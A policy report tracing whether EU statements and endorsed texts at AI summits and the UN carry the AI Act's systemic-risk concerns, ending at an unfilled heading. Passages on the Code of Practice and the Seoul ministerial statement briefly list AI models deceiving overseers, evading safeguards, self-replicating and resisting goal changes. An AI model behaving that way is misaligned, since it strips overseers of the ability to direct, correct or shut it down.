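# Whether EU diplomacy at the United Nations carries systemic-risk concerns about general-purpose AI

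## The EU's systemic-risk rules and how the EU speaks at the United Nations

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states that makes binding law for its members and sits as an observer in the United Nations General Assembly. In June 2024 its lawmakers adopted the AI Act, a regulation on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August of that year. One chapter of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, because their failure or misuse could harm society at large, a danger known in the law as systemic risk. Governments also negotiate over AI at the UN, where the EU takes part through speeches, proposals and the votes of its member states. How far EU diplomacy at the UN reflects the concern with systemic risk is largely a question of wording, and answering it requires knowing what the term means in EU law and who may speak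 for the EU there.

### What systemic risk means in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. A system that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device, for example, can count as "high-risk", which places duties on its maker. Systemic risk is a separate category that applies to a model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

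The European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* of the Act defines both general-purpose AI models and systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do many different tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. Systemic risk has three elements. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products that other firms build on it.

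"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 can later fall below it without changing.

The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market, which has no natural counterpart in a UN text, so a diplomat who wanted to use the idea there would have to drop that part. The definition also covers fundamental rights alongside public security, so a European official who speaks about rights at the UN may still be talking about systemic risk. This makes the EU's wording there harder to interpret than it first appears.

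### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. Either it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission designates it as equivalent to models that do. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

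Engineers commonly estimate the computation for training a language model at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations.

That model is just over the threshold. A model with one billion parameters trained on the same text needs a hundredth as much computation, about 10^23 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language or images starts to count as general-purpose at roughly that level. It would take 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a run at tens of millions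 of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were then developing models in the systemic-risk class.

Lawmakers chose computation because regulators can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The total includes the main training run and later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue in the same notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

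The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has a copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a text discussed below, that opens with a July 2025 statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but warned that the presumption's threshold might soon catch hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability. The Act requires the Commission to make such updates "when necessary", but the version in force at the end of July 2026 still had the figure of 10^25. A UN audience has little use for the number itself but could use the principle behind it, that the most capable models deserve scrutiny of their own, before and apart from any particular use.

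### The duties of providers

A provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties on top of those that all general-purpose providers owe, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. They appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
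- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, from development through to use;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

A "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers who release their models under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the general duties, but not from any of the four systemic-risk duties.

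The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or which dangers a provider must look for. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they have met the Act's requirements. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

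The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. One is that a model contributes to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, especially by making weapons much easier to obtain or deadlier to use. Another is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, replicates itself or resists changes to its goals. The other two are cyber offence, such as a model finding software flaws and writing attack code at scale, and harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

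According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the signatory identifies each risk, estimates its likelihood and severity, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this cycle before it puts the model on the EU market.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named in the chapter. Examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. Many of these are familiar subjects of UN human rights debates, but under the Code they count as systemic only where the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. A biased hiring tool built on an ordinary model, for example,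 raises a rights problem and perhaps counts as high-risk, but it does not pose a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, though the AI Act itself binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU.

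In the same statement, the Code's drafters called the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". They also asked the AI Office to "engage much more actively in international fora", since company reports would soon give it knowledge of frontier models that few other public bodies had. They did not name the UN, and regulators have smaller, more technical forums. But from July 2025 the EU had an agreed public vocabulary for the dangers of the most capable models that its diplomats could use.

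### The powers that began in August 2026

Providers have had to meet the duties for new models since 2 August 2025. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

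Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's new powers. The Commission may demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. It may also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and can fine a provider solely for refusing to answer an information request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says evaluators' access can extend to source code, and ranks these powers among the strongest any government has taken over frontier AI. The Commission's planned investigations of AI companies depend on these powers.

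Until that date, an EU diplomat who spoke of binding oversight of frontier models was describing rules that nobody could yet enforce with a fine. The EU then had a working regime to cite. If a lack of legal confidence at home were keeping the EU from being more specific at the UN, its language there should have grown more specific from about August 2026.

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities supervise most other parts of the Act. But the Commission does not have an exclusive right to speak for the EU at the UN.

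### Who speaks for Europe at the UN

The General Assembly is a body of states, and the EU, which is not a state, has its rights there under resolution 65/276, *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, which the Assembly adopted on 3 May 2011 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. The resolution allows four kinds of representative to present positions that the EU and its member states have agreed: the President of the European Council (who chairs the meetings of national leaders), the High Representative for foreign affairs, the Commission, and the EU's delegations, which are its permanent missions at UN seats such as New York and Geneva. The delegation usually speaks for all 27 member states in ordinary debates, and the presidents of the European Council and of the Commission appear on larger occasions. The Commission can also sign declarations outside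 the UN's procedures, but its signature commits only the Commission, not the 27 governments. Each member state remains free to speak in its own name, and may be blunter or more guarded than the common statement.

The EU has more rights in the Assembly than most observers. Its representatives speak among those of the major groups of states, and may circulate documents directly and present proposals and amendments orally. Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, called this a major breakthrough in a forum where national sovereignty still dominates. However, the EU cannot vote, co-sponsor a draft resolution or put forward candidates, and the Assembly votes on an EU amendment only if a UN member state asks it to. The United Nations press service reported that one speaker in the 2011 debate assured delegates that the EU would remain an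 observer and that no state would lose its ability to address the Assembly.

The resolution does not cover the Security Council. There, the EU relies on its own treaty, under which member states with a seat ask for the High Representative to be invited when the EU has a common position on a subject.

A common statement needs the agreement of 27 governments, so its wording tends to be something none of them objects to. A mild sentence may reflect a mild view that they all share or a sharp view that one or two governments refused to endorse, and readers cannot tell which from the sentence alone. A sharp sentence is better evidence of what the governments think, because all 27 agreed to it.

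### Four grades of wording

Comparing speeches and texts over several years requires a fixed scale. The one below was made for this report. Neither the EU nor the UN uses it, and the example sentences are invented.

| Grade | Wording | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General-purpose AI models, or systemic risk in the AI Act's sense | "Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk should test them before release." |
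| 2 | Frontier models, or their typical dangers | "The most capable AI systems could help terrorists to make a biological weapon." |
| 3 | Nothing more specific than "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | "We are committed to safe, secure and trustworthy AI for all." |
| 4 | Rights and development only | "AI must respect human rights and help to close the digital divide." |

The sentence about developers gets grade 1 because it includes both the legal category and a duty attached to it. The sentence about terrorists gets grade 2 because it omits the legal category but describes one of the four dangers the Code lists. A commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI could refer to a frontier model or to a much simpler system, so it gets grade 3, as do general remarks about the "risks" or "challenges" of AI. The sentence on rights and the digital divide gets grade 4 because it does not address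 safety.

The scale measures how close a statement is to the EU's systemic-risk rules, not how serious the speaker is or how much the subject matters. A warning that humanity may lose control of AI therefore ranks below a mention of "general-purpose AI models", even though it is more alarming. Grades 1 and 2 differ mostly in legal precision, since the typical frontier dangers (loss of human control, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattack) all appear in the Code. Grade 3 statements lack that substance, so the boundary between grades 2 and 3 matters most in judging whether the EU has carried its concern to the UN.

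Some statements are hard to grade. Speakers at the UN often call for human control over autonomous weapons, but that debate is about who decides to fire, so such a call reaches grade 2 only if the speaker connects it with the most capable models. The word "systemic" does not count by itself, because economists and human rights lawyers use it in other senses. A warning about disinformation, discrimination or privacy counts as rights and development language unless the speaker ties it to the most capable models. Disinformation is harder to grade because harmful manipulation is on the Code's list, so one could argue that every EU warning about AI and elections concerns systemic risk. However, diplomats warned about disinformation long before general-purpose models existed, and if every such warning counted, systemic risk would appear almost everywhere. This strict rule will miss some cases in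 which an official had the AI Act in mind but did not mention it.

Each speech or text receives the grade of its most specific sentence. This favors long documents, which may contain one clause on frontier models among forty paragraphs on capacity-building, so the space a subject gets matters as well as the grade.

Wording also needs to be sorted by whether the EU said it in a speech, proposed it in a negotiation, or saw it adopted in a text. Speeches take little effort and are mostly public. Proposals are better evidence of what a delegation wants, since it has to use up goodwill to make them, but UN negotiators exchange most drafts privately and few proposals become public. Adopted texts are public and carry the most weight, but they belong to the whole membership. If the EU delegation gives a grade 2 speech and member states press for the same words in the negotiation, but the Assembly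 adopts a grade 3 resolution, someone who had only the resolution would wrongly conclude that the EU never raised the matter. A reader could also wrongly credit the EU with a grade 2 phrase in an adopted text that came from one of the other 166 members.

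## The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced a non-binding declaration. The declarations are still good evidence of what European governments will accept, because the Commission needed those governments' approval to endorse one on behalf of the EU. The 27 governments give this approval through the Council, which normally authorises the Commission to negotiate and then approves the final text. Such an endorsement carries more weight than a declaration the Commission signs only for itself.

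### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Six of the countries were EU members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 members did not attend in their own name, but their governments had already seen and approved the text. The Austrian Parliament's register entry *Commission’s intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023) dates the final version to 25 October. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that all delegations voted on 30 October for the EU to endorse it.

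The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI. It defines the frontier mainly as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act has almost the same test for high-impact capabilities, but the Bletchley definition also covers narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which could include a program built only to design biological molecules.

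The signatories were concerned about deliberate misuse and about models that do not do what people intend, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing and evaluation. The declaration is grade 1 on the four-grade scale because it names general-purpose models and assigns a duty to their developers. The AI Act was seven months from adoption, so "general-purpose" was a technical term and not yet a legal one. Even so, all 27 governments had accepted the substance of the EU's later rules in an international text by the end of October 2023.

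Much of the declaration is about other things, such as human rights, the digital divide and help for developing countries. The participants disagreed on what mattered most. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but also records suggestions that wider social harms might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some also suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe.

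On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments could test new models before release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the EU and several AI companies. It included France, Germany, Italy and the French company Mistral AI. China, which had agreed to the main declaration the day before, did not take part.

### Risk thresholds in Seoul, May 2024

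South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit, which produced three texts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all of them. National leaders agreed to a declaration and a statement on safety science, and ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to a separate statement the next day. The leaders represented the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley Park. The ministers came from 27 countries, five of them EU members (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), and a representative of the EU joined them. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

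EU governments had little time to consider these texts. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission presented drafts to the governments' experts on 8 May, revised them after written comments, and submitted final versions on 13 May. It asked the Council to approve them on 21 May, the day the summit opened.

The leaders wrote mostly in general terms about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers were much more specific. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described two ways a frontier model could pose a severe risk. The model could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, make or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards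 or copying itself without permission. Both dangers appear in the EU's Code of Practice, published fourteen months later. Cyber offence, another of the Code's four risks, had featured at Bletchley Park, but the ministers in Seoul did not list it among the severe risks.

The ministers also planned to work out thresholds for such risks. This involves naming a dangerous capability, finding a way to measure it, and deciding what level of it would pose a severe risk if the developer added no safeguards. For biological weapons, evaluators would have to measure how much a model helps someone who could not otherwise make one, and governments would have to decide how much help is too much. Ministers could also consider a model's safeguards, its likely uses and how many people it reaches.

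A threshold of this kind is defined by the danger itself, which the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations only approximates, but it needs reliable tests to work. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more data and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described it as a plan to set "red lines on AI risk".

Companies made a parallel promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Agence Europe's *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and internet multinationals make safety commitments* reports that 16 companies took part, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The EU's Code later included a similar procedure, but backed by a binding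 law. The Commitments have stayed in diplomatic use, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (November 2026) lists them among the foundations for further cooperation.

### The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

In Seoul, the leaders' statement on safety science called for a network of public bodies that study and test advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States had each announced an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The leaders in Seoul proposed that such institutes share information about models, track harms and incidents, and build tests together. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reported plans for the institutes to meet in San Francisco later in 2024.

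The EU had no safety institute, but the leaders' declaration also covers "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", which fits the AI Office. The office represented the EU when the network first met in November 2024, and France belonged separately. The AI Office is an unusual member because it is part of a regulator, the Commission. The British institute needed companies' agreement to test their models before release, whereas the Commission has been able to demand access since August 2026. The network gave the EU regular contact with other governments about frontier models, but it was a technical group that most UN members had not joined.

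The summits also produced a scientific assessment. At Bletchley Park, all the countries present welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who was also on the UN's scientific advisory body, to chair the writing group. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025. The advisers overseeing it included nominees of the EU, the UN and some 30 countries. The leaders in Seoul intended to use the report to "guide and align" their policies. The EU had therefore endorsed a shared source of evidence on frontier risk more than a year before the General Assembly created its own Scientific Panel in August 2025.

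### A broader agenda in Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit. It had five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) calls this agenda broader than those of the two earlier summits.

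The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that EU governments received before the summit, has one short paragraph on trust and safety. The participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risk they promise to address in that paragraph is to information integrity, meaning the spread of false or misleading material. They do not mention frontier models, weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. The longer parts deal with access to AI, jobs, energy use and a new platform for AI projects in the public interest. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" puts the statement at grade 3.

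Member states discussed drafts at three meetings in January. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reports that all delegations voted in favour on 6 February, after two extensions of the procedure. Only Italy added a statement, saying it was not yet ready to join the public-interest platform. No government noted on record that the Seoul language was missing. Some may have asked for it in their written comments on the drafts, which are not part of the record, but they all approved the text without it.

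China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). US Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, while the British government objected that the text did too little to address national security. The weaker safety wording therefore did not persuade the United States to sign, and it contributed to the United Kingdom's refusal.

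*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an analysis of the Paris summit, called it a turning point at which France and the EU moved from strict regulation towards investment in order to compete with the United States and China. American pressure cannot fully explain the change. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the summit's governance working group met for seven months beforehand, so France, which hosted the summit and chose its broad agenda, was already preparing that agenda before the US election of November 2024.

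### Access and investment in New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth meeting, which India called the AI Impact Summit, was the first in the series with a developing country as sole host. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, including the leaders of France and Spain, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a report on the event. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. All 27 EU members are listed individually.

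The declaration is about making AI cheaper, more widely available and more useful for development. Its section on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text, while "safety", "risk" and "human rights" do not occur. The declaration therefore contains only the development half of rights and development language. It barely reaches grade 3, because it refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Companies also made new voluntary promises in New Delhi, on data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These did not extend the Seoul promises on severe risk.

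EU governments knew what they were endorsing. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft they received on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) records that the matter was on the agenda of their ambassadors in Brussels for 18 February.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, endorsed the declaration for the EU. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) uses the word "frontier" for models that Europe wants to own, in connection with a competition to build large European models and a forum of experts on Europe's capabilities. At Bletchley Park, the word had referred to the models that governments feared most. NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society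 Can't Be Ignored* (2026) quoted Virkkunen raising safety during the New Delhi summit, although the declaration she endorsed did not raise it.

Europe had economic reasons for the change of emphasis. CEPA's *AI Summitry*, which argues that growth had displaced safety at these meetings, reports that 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, compared with nearly 80% in the United States, and that Europe had less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. The United States could accept the Indian text after rejecting the French one. At the Indian summit, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*.

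### Were the summits a small club?

Critics complained from the start that a few governments were deciding matters that affected everyone. The 28 countries at Bletchley Park were about a seventh of the UN's membership, and only ten were behind the leaders' texts in Seoul. Fortune (2023) noted that civil society groups also felt shut out of the Bletchley summit, although its declaration gave them a part in AI safety. In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Paris summit that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while power over AI sat "in the hands of a few".

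The UK government (2023) had already responded to part of this criticism by stressing that the countries at Bletchley Park came from Africa, the Middle East and Asia as well as from the West. They included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Later hosts brought in more countries. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, delayed its own declaration to collect more endorsements. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 when the text appeared, and the official list now has 92. The UK's reply is convincing for the declarations but less so for the technical work, because only a small group took part in the discussions on testing and the network of institutes.

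As the number of signatories grew, the wording on severe risks became weaker. The first two summits are evidence that developing countries were willing to accept language on frontier risks. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed to the warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, and all of them except Brazil joined the Seoul ministers' statement on weapons and human oversight. As the wording weakened, the hosts' priorities also changed and a new American government hostile to regulation took office, and either could explain much of the weakening.

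### Links between the summits and the UN

The summits' work overlapped with the UN's from the beginning. Participants at Bletchley Park welcomed the work of the UN's advisory body on AI and hoped the planned scientific report would complement it. But the Bletchley Declaration mentions the UN only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals and otherwise refers to "existing international fora". In Seoul, the leaders welcomed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted that March, and looked forward to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy then under negotiation.

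The ministers' statement in Seoul contains a more substantial link to the UN. Immediately after the passage on chemical and biological weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with Security Council resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state actors. They then stressed "the importance of multilateral discussion to promote AI safety and security". In May 2024, the EU and five of its members had therefore connected a specific danger of frontier models with existing UN security law. An EU diplomat in New York could have raised the subject by citing a text the EU had already signed.

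In Paris the participants made a firmer commitment to UN institutions, reaffirming that they would start the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel and align other work on AI governance with them. However, the Paris statement omits the earlier wording about frontier models. It supports the UN as a place to discuss AI but does not propose that the UN discuss the severe risks named in Seoul. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the UN, although Guterres attended the summit and spoke about the new panel. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) argued that the Global Dialogue would have to supply the accountability mechanisms that the Indian text lacked, and that the UN was well placed to propose common safety frameworks.

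It is harder to establish whether Europeans proposed any of these links. The Council's notes show that member states commented on the Seoul and Paris drafts, but do not attribute any sentence to a government. France is the best candidate, because it chaired the Paris summit with India, and a French diplomat, Henri Verdier, led the governance working group with an Indian colleague. Yet the commitment in the Paris statement repeats what UN members had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, so including it took little initiative. A reference to frontier risk in one of the General Assembly's own texts would be stronger evidence that the summits' concerns had reached the UN, because countries that never attended a summit would also have had to accept it.

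## The General Assembly's texts on AI, 2024 and 2025

Five texts contain most of what the General Assembly agreed on civilian AI between March 2024 and December 2025. Three are resolutions on AI: 78/265, which the United States led, 78/311, which China led, and 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The other two, the Global Digital Compact and the outcome of a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20), cover digital policy as a whole. None of the five is legally binding. The Assembly adopted the three AI resolutions and the WSIS+20 outcome by consensus, without a vote, so any member that objected strongly to a phrase had a good chance of keeping it out.

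### Six terms in five texts

Five of the search terms are close to the wording of the EU's systemic-risk rules: "general-purpose", "frontier", "systemic", "catastrophic" and "loss of control". The sixth, "safe, secure and trustworthy", is the UN's usual phrase for AI safety in general. The grades follow the four-grade scale, where grade 3 means only general language about safety or risk.

| Text | The five specific terms | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Grade |
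|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | None | About 24 times | 3 |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | None | 5 times | 3 |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | No count | No count | 3, less certain |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | None | Once | 3 |
| WSIS+20 outcome, December 2025 | None | None | 3, barely |

The count covers the four separate resolutions. The Compact is an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. Its grade is less certain than the others because it rests on a single passage on new risks. The search does find "regardless of frontiers" in the WSIS+20 outcome, but the phrase is quoted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and refers to national borders.

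All 27 EU governments had accepted more specific language than this elsewhere. Almost five months before the first of these resolutions, they had approved the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to general-purpose models and catastrophic harm. Before the second, the EU had also endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, which covers biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

The absence of frontier-risk language from these texts does not prove that the EU never raised the subject in negotiations, because a word count cannot show what delegations proposed and failed to get. For the two AI resolutions of 2024, the Assembly's official documents begin with the tabled draft, after most of the bargaining was over. Successive drafts of resolution 79/325 are public, so it is possible to date a change, but not to tell which government asked for it. The WSIS+20 record is the most open,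 with published drafts and written contributions from the EU, but delegations also bargained in private.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, on 21 March 2024. The tabled draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, including 19 of the EU's 27 members. Austria, Poland and Portugal were among the eight that had not yet joined. Countries could still sign on after the draft was tabled, and SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* put the final number of co-sponsors at more than 120.

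The resolution defines safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems mostly in terms of rights and development, although its title suggests a focus on safety. Such systems are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", responsible, respectful of human rights and privacy, and oriented towards sustainable development. Only reliability has much to do with whether a powerful model behaves as its developers intend, and none of these qualities concerns what a malicious user could do with it. The resolution still receives a grade 3 because it uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

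The preamble's list of dangers has a similar balance. Most of it concerns slower progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, wider digital divides, discrimination, unreliable information and violations of rights, and accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" come last. The Bletchley Declaration had linked those last two dangers to the most capable models and to catastrophic harm, but the resolution does not link them to either.

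The resolution comes closer to EU law in the practices it encourages governments to promote: testing AI systems and reducing risks before release, reporting incidents afterwards, and investing in security, including physical security. These correspond to the AI Act's four duties for models with systemic risk, but the Assembly encouraged them for all AI systems and did not require anyone to adopt them. The United States led the drafting, and governments had already discussed testing and evaluation at Bletchley Park, so the similarity does not show that Europeans supplied the wording.

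One clause, on sharing information about benefits and risks, refers to "advanced artificial intelligence systems". It does not define them, identify any danger specific to them or place any duty on their developers, so it falls short of grade 2. The resolution mentions large language models, the best-known type of general-purpose model, only in a passage on linguistic diversity in training data.

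The speech introducing the resolution was graver than the text. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI "poses existential, universal challenges", according to SC Media, and the United Nations press service also recorded the word "existential". She went on to mention deepfakes and their effect on political debate, so she may have used the word loosely, without meaning human extinction.

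China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 sponsors and support from the United States, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said that China's was about capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to use AI.

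The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) repeats the American resolution's opening words on the improper or malicious use of AI but drops the list of harms that followed them. It says only that such use "could pose potential risks and challenges". The Assembly also noted that open models bring both benefits and potential risks, without naming the risks. Open release matters a great deal for frontier safety because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone has been free to download.

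China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations among member states. EU governments may have asked for stronger language in any of them. But a resolution about training and equipment was unlikely to include such language, so its absence is weak evidence of what the EU wanted from the UN.

### The Global Digital Compact

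In September 2024, world leaders at the Summit of the Future in New York adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue. The Compact also contains the gravest general warning in the five texts, that the "pace and power of emerging technologies" are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This warning covers all emerging technologies and specifies no danger, so a diplomat could cite it about gene editing or surveillance as well as frontier models.

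The first draft had opened more mildly. Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces its opening paragraphs, which said that the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies harms everyone and then committed governments to "anticipate and mitigate risks". Missed use means failing to use a technology that would have helped, which is a development concern. Negotiators made the opening more serious between the spring and September of 2024, but the two versions do not show who wanted the change.

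The EU spoke publicly about the Compact while those talks were under way, at a meeting of a UN commission on science and technology on 17 April 2024. In its *Statement on behalf of the EU and its Member States* (2024), the European Union asked for "clear and robust links" between the Compact and the WSIS review and warned against duplication. Because the meeting was about the WSIS review, the statement is weak evidence of what the EU sought for AI in the Compact itself.

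### How the Panel and the Dialogue got their mandates

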